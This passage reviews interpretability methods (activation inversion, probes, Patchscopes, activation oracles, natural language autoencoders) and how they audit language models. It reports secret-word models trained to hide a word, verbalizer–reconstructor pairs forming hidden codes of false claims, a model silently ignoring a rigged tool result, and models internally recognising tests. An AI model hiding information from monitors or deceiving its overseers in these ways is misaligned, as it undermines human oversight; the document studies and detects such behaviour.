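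Anyone who logs activations for an audit should therefore protect them like the users' own text. Adding noise is not an easy substitute for that protection. Bell tested 1,536 noise settings in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026), and none kept the activations moderately useful while also giving moderate privacy against an attacker who knew the type of noise.

### Different prompts, different activations

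Nikolaou and colleagues also proved that two different prompts almost never give a language model the same activation at the last position. The theorem has these conditions:

- The model is a transformer that reads from left to right, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length.
- All its components are smooth functions (strictly, real-analytic ones), which includes common choices such as GELU but not ReLU.
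- Its starting weights come from a continuous random distribution, such as the normal distribution.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, each with a step size between 0 and 1.

Under these conditions, the probability that any two prompts share an activation is zero.

To see why, suppose a model has a single weight, w, and one prompt gives the activation w² while another gives 2w. These are equal only when w is 0 or 2, and a random w has zero probability of being exactly either. With millions of weights, the settings at which two given prompts give the same activation still have zero total probability, unless the activations match at every setting. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out that exception by constructing, for each pair of prompts, a setting at which the two activations differ. There are finitely many pairs, so the probability that a random setting makes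 any pair match is also zero, and gradient descent almost surely doesn't move the weights to such a setting.

Smoothness matters because a ReLU can be flat. If the activations were max(0, w) and max(0, 2w), both would be zero for every negative w, and a random w would often be negative.

The theorem also assumes that numbers have unlimited precision. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has about 10^19,728 possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts of about 3,900 tokens than possible vectors, so some of those prompts must share a vector. However, nearly all prompts of that length are gibberish, so this doesn't show that any two ordinary texts share one.

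Collisions seem very rare. Nikolaou and colleagues compared all 5 billion or so pairs of 100,000 prompts and found no collisions in any of six models. They then added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the closest activations, which gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found none. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but found a few with activations rounded to 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues found none with 4-bit rounding, but they rounded the weights rather than the activations.

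*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) extends the mathematics to edited activations and concludes that almost surely no prompt could produce them. This result doesn't by itself make an edited activation abnormal, so it is a weaker objection to interventions than it may seem. Prompts are finite in number, so their activations are isolated points, and moving one even slightly will almost always miss all the others. The size of the edit is still a better guide to whether the activation is abnormal.

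### Whether a property is present

If every prompt has its own activation, then the activation determines every property of the prompt. For example, the prompt "What is 48 × 17?" determines the answer, 816, so the last token's activation determines it too, even in an early layer, before the model has multiplied anything. If "encodes" is defined by mutual information, the model encodes 816 from the start, along with the number of vowels in the prompt.

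Presence in this sense is a very weak condition. A cryptographic hash, a short scrambled code computed from a text, is also different for every text in practice, but nobody can read the text's subject from it. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes a related distinction between a strict mathematical sense of "invertible" and a practical one, in which someone can find a function that recovers the input. The closest two prompts in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B were only 0.001 apart, so activations can be distinct and still hard to tell apart.

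Nikolaou and colleagues argue that their result gives probing a sound foundation, because a failed probe can no longer mean that the information is missing. Within the theorem's conditions, they are right, but the result also makes a successful probe less informative, since the information had to be there. Researchers still need to measure how easily a reader can extract the property and whether the model uses it. If a linear probe trained on many multiplication problems can predict the answers to new ones from layer 20 but not from layer 2, the layers in between have probably done some of the computation. An intervention can then test whether the output depends on what they computed.

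### What a success or a failure allows

A successful stitch shows that the sender's activations separate the classes in a form that this connector can convert into something the receiver classifies correctly. The claim that both networks rely on the same features needs further evidence, such as results from cue conflicts or the adjusted images.

A failed stitch may only mean that training didn't find a good connector. Smith and colleagues could not join a network trained on repainted ImageNet pictures to a standard ImageNet network, reaching at most 49% accuracy against the receiver's 76%. They suggest that the sender may have been too weak at its own task. They also hadn't tuned the training for any of their ImageNet connectors. A failure is more informative if the same procedure can join the receiver to itself and to a copy trained from different starting weights.

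If a decoder can exactly reconstruct a long, unpredictable text from an activation, the activation contained enough information to identify the text. If the reconstruction is only approximate, the investigator should also give the decoder an activation from an unrelated text, to see how much of the output is guesswork. Even an exact reconstruction doesn't show that the model uses the recovered information.

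Failing to reconstruct a prompt from a layer's activations is only weak evidence that the activations lack the information. An older optimisation method recovered none of the GPT-2 prompts that SIPIT recovered perfectly, despite running for more than an hour and a half on each.

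## Having a language model describe an activation

A reconstructed prompt shows what text went into a model, but an investigator usually wants to know what information the model derived from it. One way to find out is to put one of the model's activations into a language model's prompt in place of a word and have that language model, called a verbalizer, describe the activation in ordinary sentences. Unlike a probe, a verbalizer can report properties that nobody thought to test for.

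### Reading an activation without any training

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, multiplies an activation from an intermediate layer by the model's final matrix, as if the model had stopped there, and lists the tokens with the highest logits. It works poorly on early layers, whose activations aren't in the form the final matrix was trained to decode, and it returns only single tokens.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) adapted activation patching to get descriptions in words. The investigator writes a second prompt that contains a placeholder and encourages the model to say what is there. They then replace the placeholder's activation at a chosen layer with one copied from the original run, and read how the model continues.

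The second prompt can be a simple pattern, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". A model that follows the pattern will repeat whatever is at the question mark. Other prompts ask for a description. When researchers copied the activation at the last word of "Alexander the Great" from successive layers into such a prompt, the model described first Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander, so it seems to combine the three words gradually.

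The second run doesn't include the original text, so the activation is the only source of information about it. As with a decoder, though, the model may add details from its own knowledge. If the description mentions Macedon, for example, the activation may have contained only Alexander's name. On twelve tasks that involved retrieving a fact or attribute, this method beat trained probes on six and did about as well on five.

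Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, developed a similar method at about the same time. They put the activation into five placeholders at the third layer and had the model summarise the "message". The model often kept writing after it had run out of information from the activation, so they scored each word:

relevancy = p(word, with the activation) − p(word, without it)

Both probabilities are conditional on the earlier words of the description. Suppose the description is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". If "Mount" has a probability of 60% with the activation and 0.1% without it, its score is about 0.60. If "attraction" has probabilities of 70% and 69%, its score is 0.01, so it probably comes from the model's usual phrasing. The score can underrate the later parts of a name. After "Mount", "Everest" might have a probability of 95% with the activation and 50% without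 it, so it would score only 0.45 even if the activation specified the whole name.

### Training on questions with known answers

These methods rely on a model that has never learned to read activations. The inserted vector can also put the model in an unfamiliar state, as with other kinds of patching, and Barez and colleagues warn that this may distort the description.

LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains a copy of the model to describe activations. Each training example consists of an activation, a question and the correct answer. The researchers know the answer because they planted the information. For example, they might instruct the target model to give its next reply a touch of triumphant hubris. The question is then how the assistant words its replies, and the correct answer mentions self-assured victory. The copy receives the activation and the question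 but not the instruction.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers, which they called activation oracles, on a broader set of about a million examples. Of these, 64,000 came from LatentQA and 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the other 600,000, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after those the activations came from. Such examples can be made from any text without human labels. Training on the full mixture gave the best results in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test.

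An oracle's prompt might read "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where each of the first three question marks holds the place of one activation. After the oracle's second layer, a program changes the activation at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at that position, v is the activation from the target model, and ‖h‖ is the length of h. Suppose h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 40). The rule keeps v's direction but rescales it to length 5, giving (0, 5), and adds this to h to get (3, 9). A v of (0, 80) would give the same result. The oracle can therefore accept vectors of very different lengths, including the difference between two models' activations, but it loses any information stored only in a vector's length.

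LatentQA overwrites h instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, the oracle's activations at the placeholders grew during training by a factor of 20 with injection after the first layer and 100,000 after the second. Later layers can only add to the vector they receive, so they would have little effect on one that long. Adding a vector matched to the length of h solved the problem. Overwriting can still work in other set-ups, such as the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5, which overwrites the activation with a vector of fixed length at the earliest layer.

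How well an oracle works can depend heavily on which layer of the target model the activations come from. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested oracles on models trained to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. For Qwen3.6-27B, the oracle named the word 6% of the time when given activations from halfway through the model and 41% of the time when given activations from three-quarters of the way through. The oracle's ratings of its own confidence didn't help predict whether its answers were correct. The share of twenty sampled answers that agreed was a much better predictor.

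### A description that must lead back to the vector

Nobody knows everything an activation contains, so nobody can write a complete reference description of it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need one. The method trains two copies of the target model together as a natural language autoencoder (NLA). One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a description, and the other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone.

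The verbalizer's prompt contains a placeholder for a vector and an instruction to describe that vector in four or five short passages. The activation is multiplied by a fixed constant and replaces the placeholder's token vector before the first layer. As a rule of thumb, the constant should make the activation longer than about 75% of ordinary activations at the layer it came from. The reconstructor keeps only the target model's layers up to that same layer. It takes the description as input, and a learned linear step turns its activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

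If h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstruction, the training loss and the usual score are

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

FVE stands for fraction of variance explained, and h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Suppose an activation h is (0.6, 0.8) and its reconstruction ĥ is (0.8, 0.6). The squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the average squared error is also 0.08 and the average squared distance from the mean is 0.4, the FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.4 = 0.8.

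Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every activation to length 1, so only its direction matters. If the reconstruction also has length 1, the squared error equals 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two vectors. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the training reward in this form.

Training goes as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads many snippets of text and lists what a language model would probably be using to predict the next words.
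2. The verbalizer learns to produce these lists from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. After this warm start, the FVE is about 0.3 to 0.4.
3. The verbalizer then writes several new descriptions of each activation.
4. The reconstructor turns each description into a vector, and the program scores it by how small the squared error is.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the better-scoring descriptions more probable and the others less so.
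6. The reconstructor takes an ordinary training step towards the true activations.
7. Steps 3 to 6 repeat until the FVE reaches about 0.6 to 0.8.

An important fact may account for very little of the variance in an activation, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that the description contains 70% of the facts in the activation. The score can also come from the most recent wording in the original text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received only the last 12 tokens of that text and no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64.

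### Why the text stays readable

The loss only compares vectors, so it doesn't penalize a false statement that helps the reconstructor find the right vector. For example, the two models could come to use "purple teapot" as a code for French legal writing, and the loss would fall as long as the reconstructor could decode it.

The warm start gives training a readable starting point. In early runs without it, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text even as the FVE rose. A second safeguard is a penalty on changes in writing style. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains, it compares the verbalizer's current next-token probabilities, p, with those it had after the warm start, q:

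penalty = Σ p × ln(p/q)

Suppose the verbalizer gave each of two words a probability of 50% after the warm start and now gives them 90% and 10%. The penalty is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37, which training multiplies by a small weight. Gibberish gets a large penalty because the warm-started model would hardly ever write it. The penalty can still be small for a fluent falsehood, and NLA descriptions do contain confabulations, which are specific false claims.

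To look for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor wasn't relying much on exact wording or order. But a code made of false statements would survive all three changes, because a good paraphrase of a false statement makes the same false claim. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found codes of this kind in an artificial setting where the true contents were known. When verbalizers and reconstructors were trained together, they consistently came to depend on false statements.

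### From rabbit to mouse

The reconstructor also lets an investigator edit a description and test the effect on the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually followed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit.

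The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into two vectors, and subtracting one from the other gave a direction, Δ. Errors that the reconstructor made in both cases cancelled out. They then added this direction to the model's activation at the line break:

h → h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

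The number α sets the strength of the steering. At 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation. At that strength and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the line endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended "a mouse in a house of a cat".

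This is some evidence that the description identified a plan that affected the rhyme. But the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might make that word more likely anywhere. Also, replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited description did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme. Steering may have succeeded because it exaggerated the difference, or because it acted through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, be spread over several tokens, or be lost in reconstruction. The layer is a plausible cause, since replacing the whole activation consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the plan.

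Another experiment avoids the problem with the word "mouse". A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, and added the resulting direction at a single token. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did, and every answer was still a number. The edited descriptions did not include a request for odd numbers, so the change is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using. However, the model's original tendency to give even numbers was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

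### Cases from audits

Some early versions of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in another language. In one case the reply was in Russian, and the only obvious clue in the prompt was the word "vodka". NLA descriptions mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The researchers examined five transcripts, each with a reply in a different language. In all five, the descriptions named the language of the reply well before the model began writing in it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

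The pattern suggested a mistake in the training data. If someone had translated prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, the model would have learned to guess a user's native language from faint clues. The researchers searched the data and found such examples. This strongly supports the explanation, because the faulty examples exist whether or not the descriptions are accurate. Retraining the model without these examples would test whether they caused the problem.

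An oracle might not have led to the same discovery, because someone would have had to think of asking about Russian. The question would also have given the oracle a hint. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by about 10 percentage points.

In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then used that answer. A separate method, which traces how internal features influence an output, supported this account. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers did not conclude that it had planned to deceive.

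Researchers also use NLAs to look for signs that a model represents its situation as a test without saying so in its reply. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding, 26% of transcripts from a coding benchmark, and under 1% of ordinary conversations.

To get these rates, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned an evaluation. Under this rule, if 1% of descriptions wrongly mentioned an evaluation, independently of one another, about 40% of transcripts would be flagged. The low rate in ordinary conversations shows that false alarms are far rarer than that on everyday text, but they could be more common on text that looks like an exam. The researchers therefore rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations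 to make them more realistic. The rates fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although some of the differences were within the margin of error. The researchers recommend using the rates only for comparisons, not as estimates of how strongly the model represents a situation as a test.

### Choosing among the methods

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) groups the logit lens, oracles and NLAs as methods that produce text from an activation alone. They differ greatly in how much compute they need.

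| Method | Training needed | Input | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | One activation | Ranked list of tokens | One matrix multiplication |
| Patchscopes and SelfIE | None, if the model reads its own activations | One activation and a prompt | Free text | One short reply |
| LatentQA | Planted facts with questions and answers | Activations and a question | An answer | Fine-tuning, then one short reply per question |
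| Activation oracle | About a million mixed examples | One or more activations and a question | An answer | 10 GPU-hours of training for an 8B model, 90 for a 70B model |
| Natural language autoencoder | Warm start, then reinforcement learning on two models | One activation | A description of up to about 500 tokens | About 580 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for a 27B model |

The GPU-hours are for high-end Nvidia chips, H200s for the 70B oracle and H100s for the rest. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript, with 500 tokens per description, would mean generating 5 million tokens.

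An investigator with a specific question can start with an oracle, or with a probe if labelled examples exist. An NLA is more useful when the investigator doesn't know what to ask. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that training a new NLA for a fine-tuned copy of a model would cost more than the audit. A new one isn't always needed, since *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* found that existing NLAs lost little FVE on lightly fine-tuned copies.

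### Improved recipes

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue that many LatentQA questions are hard to answer from the activations, so training on them encourages vague answers and guessing. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. They also used activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, trained the oracle to predict text that the target model had written itself, and doubled the injection strength.

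Together, these changes raised the score on their set of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The largest single gain came from the new questions, which brought the score to 0.310. Bauer and colleagues nevertheless call the gain in capability marginal and think the main benefit is that answers are more specific and follow instructions better. On Qwen3-8B, every oracle that used the NLA injection method did worse than those that added the vector after the second layer, though the researchers did not test this formally.

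Giving an oracle activations from more positions also helped. When Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 with the last activation alone and 2.10 with the last 50. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a later method, by Choi and colleagues, that copies activations from every layer of the target model into the matching layers of the oracle.

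Bazzani and Mossing made similar changes to NLAs for Qwen3-8B. Their verbalizer receives activations from 28 layers and a weighted summary of earlier positions, but the reconstructor still only has to recover one layer. This version did better than a standard NLA on most of their tests. A drawback of supplying 12 neighbouring activations directly was that the descriptions copied runs averaging 11 tokens from the original text, compared with 3 for the standard version.

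One way to reduce false claims is to reward accuracy during training. In one experiment, another language model compared each description with the text and several possible continuations, then scored it from 1 to 9. When this reward applied throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims but became vague. For an announcement about a Korean language event at Cornell, the standard NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the version with the reward described an academic event, probably at a university. Using the reward only for the last 50 of 550 training rounds made claims more accurate with much less loss of detail.

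For long transcripts, an investigator can average the activations over a stretch of text and have a language model describe the average. The best length for the stretch depends on how widely the information is spread. Averaging made secret words harder to find, because their signal was strongest at the start of the reply. It made fabricated facts easier to detect, as long as the stretch was no longer than the fabricated passage.

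More training does not always make an NLA more useful. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, every score rose during the first 100 rounds. After that, the NLAs kept improving at reconstruction and at revealing secret words, but got worse at revealing when a passage of prose was written or how the model had solved a maths problem. A description has limited room, so details that help rebuild the vector may push out details that an auditor needs. A developer should therefore use tests that resemble the planned audit, not the FVE alone, to decide when to stop training.

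## Checking that a description comes from the activation

Suppose an activation oracle receives activations from the prompt "My name is Maria Silva" and answers that her favourite food is pizza. Maria is invented, but the target model was trained on biographies in which she loves pizza, so the answer is correct. The answer could still have come from any of three sources.

| Source | How it could produce "pizza" | Control |
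|---|---|---|
| The target model | It recalled the fact on reading the name and added it to the activation | Keep the text the same and change what the target model has learned |
| The input text | Pizza came up earlier in the conversation, and the oracle recovered those words | Give the text, without activations, to an ordinary language model |
| The verbalizer's own knowledge | Many people like pizza, so the oracle guessed | Ask about facts that only one of the two models has learned |

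Only the first source reveals something about the target model that a reader of the prompt couldn't know. The second is text inversion, in which the verbalizer reconstructs the input from the activation and answers from that. Removing the activation wouldn't expose text inversion, because the verbalizer needs the activation to recover the text.

### What the text alone can answer

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compared Patchscopes and a verbalizer trained on LatentQA with a baseline that received only the text and the question. All three used Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison covered six fact-extraction tasks that earlier papers had used to test verbalizers.

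| Task | Text only | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Position an athlete plays | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Company that makes a product | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |

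The trained verbalizer did better on the two athlete tasks, but the scoring may explain that. An answer counted only if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens, and training on LatentQA had taught the verbalizer to answer briefly. With a second model, Ministral-8B, the baseline averaged 0.68 and the verbalizer 0.61. When the two tie, we can't tell from these tasks whether the verbalizer relied on the text alone or also reported something else.

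The next experiment tested whether text inversion could produce such scores:

1. The researchers trained a copy of Llama to rebuild a text from its layer-15 activations, using 8.8 million web passages.
2. This copy rebuilt the text of each task, with some errors.
3. An ordinary Llama model, which never received an activation, answered the question from the rebuilt text.

The answers again averaged 0.64. When the researchers rebuilt the text from a single activation, the best version averaged 0.31. Patchscopes scored 0.38, but it got one attempt for each layer of the verbalizer and needed only one to be correct. With one source layer and one attempt, it scored about 0.10.

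Some researchers now use text inversion on purpose. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, describe a system that rebuilds the source text and has a separate model answer from it, so a user can inspect the rebuilt text. It recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist and 9.3 points more of the details than the strongest alternative. This helps someone who wants to know the input, but it also means that a verbalizer can use text inversion to score well on a test of how much of the input it recovers.

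Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) face the same problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably score highly on all their tests of informativeness. They use these tests only to compare NLAs with one another. They also found that descriptions sometimes quote the input word for word. A 500-token description can't reproduce a long prompt in full, but a short quotation may be enough to answer a question.

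### Facts that only one model knows

To separate the target model's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues invented people and gave each a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. In the first dataset, these facts fitted the person's name. In the second, the researchers shuffled the facts among the people. In the third, they also invented the countries, foods and other answers. They then fine-tuned target models on biographies and interviews. The table gives average accuracy over the six attributes.

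| What the models had learned | Text only | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target knows facts that fit the names | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Target knows shuffled facts | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Target knows invented facts | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both models know invented facts | – | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Only the verbalizer knows invented facts | – | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The verbalizer named the right country for 72% of people (first row), but the second row suggests that it was guessing from their names. When it read activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones.

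In the last two rows, the scores are about the same whether or not the target model had learned the facts, so nothing suggests that its knowledge contributed. Li and colleagues argue that a faithful verbalizer would have scored zero in the last row. That standard is right in principle, but the scores are less striking than they look because the verbalizer could guess. It had learned the possible answers, and this version of the dataset had at most ten per attribute, so random guesses would be right at least 10% of the time. Patchscopes' many attempts would also have raised its chance of a correct guess.

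The zeros in the third row also have more than one possible cause. The verbalizer would have had to write words it had never seen, and the activations may not have contained the facts in a readable form. In the version with ten answers, a linear probe trained on some of the people averaged only 0.25 on the others.

### One text, three secret words

Secret-word models provide the strongest evidence that a verbalizer can report something the target model added. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* examines twelve of them, made by fine-tuning three copies of each of four base models to hint at "moon", "ship" or "snow" without ever writing the word. The researchers applied each base model's existing NLA, unchanged, to that model's three copies.

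The user's message was the same for all three copies and contained none of the secret words. At positions in this message, the descriptions included the copy's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time, and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. The difference must have come from the activations rather than from text inversion or the verbalizer's own knowledge, because the text and the verbalizer were the same for every copy.

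Karvonen and colleagues report similar successes with activation oracles. On secret-word models made from Gemma-2-9B, their oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. They also rebuilt the dataset of invented people with shuffled facts, using prompts that contained only a name. Accuracy on three open models rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full training mixture. Accuracy on Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35%. Some of the rise on the open models could reflect better guessing, which could be measured by testing the oracles on activations from the original models, which never saw the biographies.

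Several conditions separate these results from the failures:

- **Familiar answers.** The verbalizer already knew the word "moon", but it had never seen the invented foods and countries.
- **How the target model uses the fact.** A secret-word model needs its word to give hints, so the word is probably active throughout the conversation. A person's favourite food matters only when someone asks about it. Karvonen and colleagues also found that their target models answered over 80% of open questions about the people but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so the knowledge was fragile.
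- **The verbalizer's training.** The oracles had a much broader mixture of examples than LatentQA alone. However, oracles trained only on LatentQA already did about as well on the secret-keeping tests as the best earlier methods that used internals, so this can't be the whole explanation.
- **The layer.** Li and colleagues mostly averaged over the first 15 layers, while the oracles read from halfway through the model and the NLAs from about two-thirds.

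None of these experiments varied the conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task may also leave unusually clear traces in its activations. To reduce this problem, Karvonen and colleagues used secret-word models whose training data was 90% ordinary chat, but a secret learned during normal training could still be harder to read.

An investigator who has both the original model and the fine-tuned one can remove much of the text's influence by giving both the same prompt and passing the verbalizer the difference between their activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that this revealed the secret word for most of the models tested. Karvonen and colleagues did the same with a model trained to give risky financial advice, and their oracle identified the subject of the training from a harmless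 prompt.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) adds two useful controls. One fixes the text of the model's reply, so that differences in wording can't reveal the secret. The other uses unrelated prompts, such as "What is 15 times 27?", and treats an oracle as biased or guessing if it still names the secret. The second control could be too strict if fine-tuning had spread traces of the secret into every activation. Running the original model on the same prompts would help distinguish an oracle that reads such traces from one that is biased or guessing.

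### False details in fluent descriptions

A description can depend on the activation and still contain confabulations. In one example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA wrongly described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning the source *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. To study such errors, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from descriptions by the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 and compare them with the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the text's subject. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, although reconstruction improved.

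The researchers read descriptions by four rules:

1. Trust themes more than specific details.
2. Give more weight to a claim that recurs in the descriptions of several tokens.
3. Check claims about the input against the input itself.
4. Treat claims about the model's reasoning as hypotheses, and test them by another method.

The second rule has some support, because true claims about the text recurred across the last ten tokens more often than false ones. But all this evidence concerns claims about the input. Nobody could check claims about the model's reasoning in the same way, so the rules may work less well for them.

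Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to judge individual claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* describes a stricter audit, which replaced each of 1,517 specific claims from a Qwen2.5-7B NLA with a false alternative. The original descriptions scored 0.84 for reconstruction, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, yet only about 2% of the replacements noticeably lowered the score. The true share of claims that affect reconstruction is probably higher, because in a separate control the measure detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Even so, a good reconstruction score is almost no evidence for any particular name or date in a description.

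The same work shows how to detect a private code between a verbalizer and its reconstructor. The investigator trains a second reconstructor that has never seen the verbalizer's output and repeats the audit with it. In artificial tests, the share of coded claims that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

Oracles confabulate too, and a question can make the errors harder to spot. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle about a model's answer to a query on bypassing electronic locks, the oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

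### How much confidence an answer deserves

Oracles often guess, so an investigator needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones. Torrielli and colleagues compared five measures of confidence on four oracles. They used 20 secret words, 100 prompts and three questions, which gave 6,000 samples per oracle. An oracle without activations would receive the same input for every word, so it could be right at most one time in 20.

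The table compares three of the measures. In forced choice, the investigator calculates the probability the oracle gives to each of the 20 candidate words, instead of having it write an answer. The AUROC columns show how well each measure separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

| Oracle | Correct, free answer | Correct, forced choice | AUROC, written confidence | AUROC, agreement of 20 samples | AUROC, forced choice |
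|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

When asked to write its confidence, the Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time. These figures differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 56 to 78 percentage points. The average gap was 6 to 18 points when confidence was measured by the share of samples that agreed.

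Forced choice helps because generic words compete with the right one in a free answer. Suppose the right word is "moon", and an oracle gives "secret" a probability of 40%, "password" 20%, "moon" 6%, and "ship" and "snow" 2% each. Its free answer will probably be "secret". If the only candidates are "moon", "ship" and "snow", the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100%, and "moon" gets 60%. Most wrong free answers in the study named none of the 20 words, and forced choice found the right word in a third to a half of those cases.

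A similar problem affects yes-or-no questions. Bauer and colleagues found that Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question. In a test for sycophancy, an oracle was right 50% of the time, but the difference between its logits for "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83. Someone who counted only the written answers would have concluded that the oracle had learned nothing.

Forced choice needs a list of candidates, and it always picks one of them even if the right answer isn't on the list. Without a list, repeated sampling is the best option. In another secret-word test, Bauer and colleagues took ten samples per item and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items remained. Out of 1,000 items, that means keeping about 183 correct answers and discarding about 283 other correct ones. Agreement also doesn't show that an answer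 is true, because a verbalizer that always guesses a person's country from their name will give the same answer every time.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Even an accurate description may not explain what the activation does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, published in October 2026, argues that reconstruction tests only whether a description contains enough information to find the right vector. It gives the example of a description with two parts: the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to locate the vector, the description could score just as well even if the second part, about the activation's purpose, is false.

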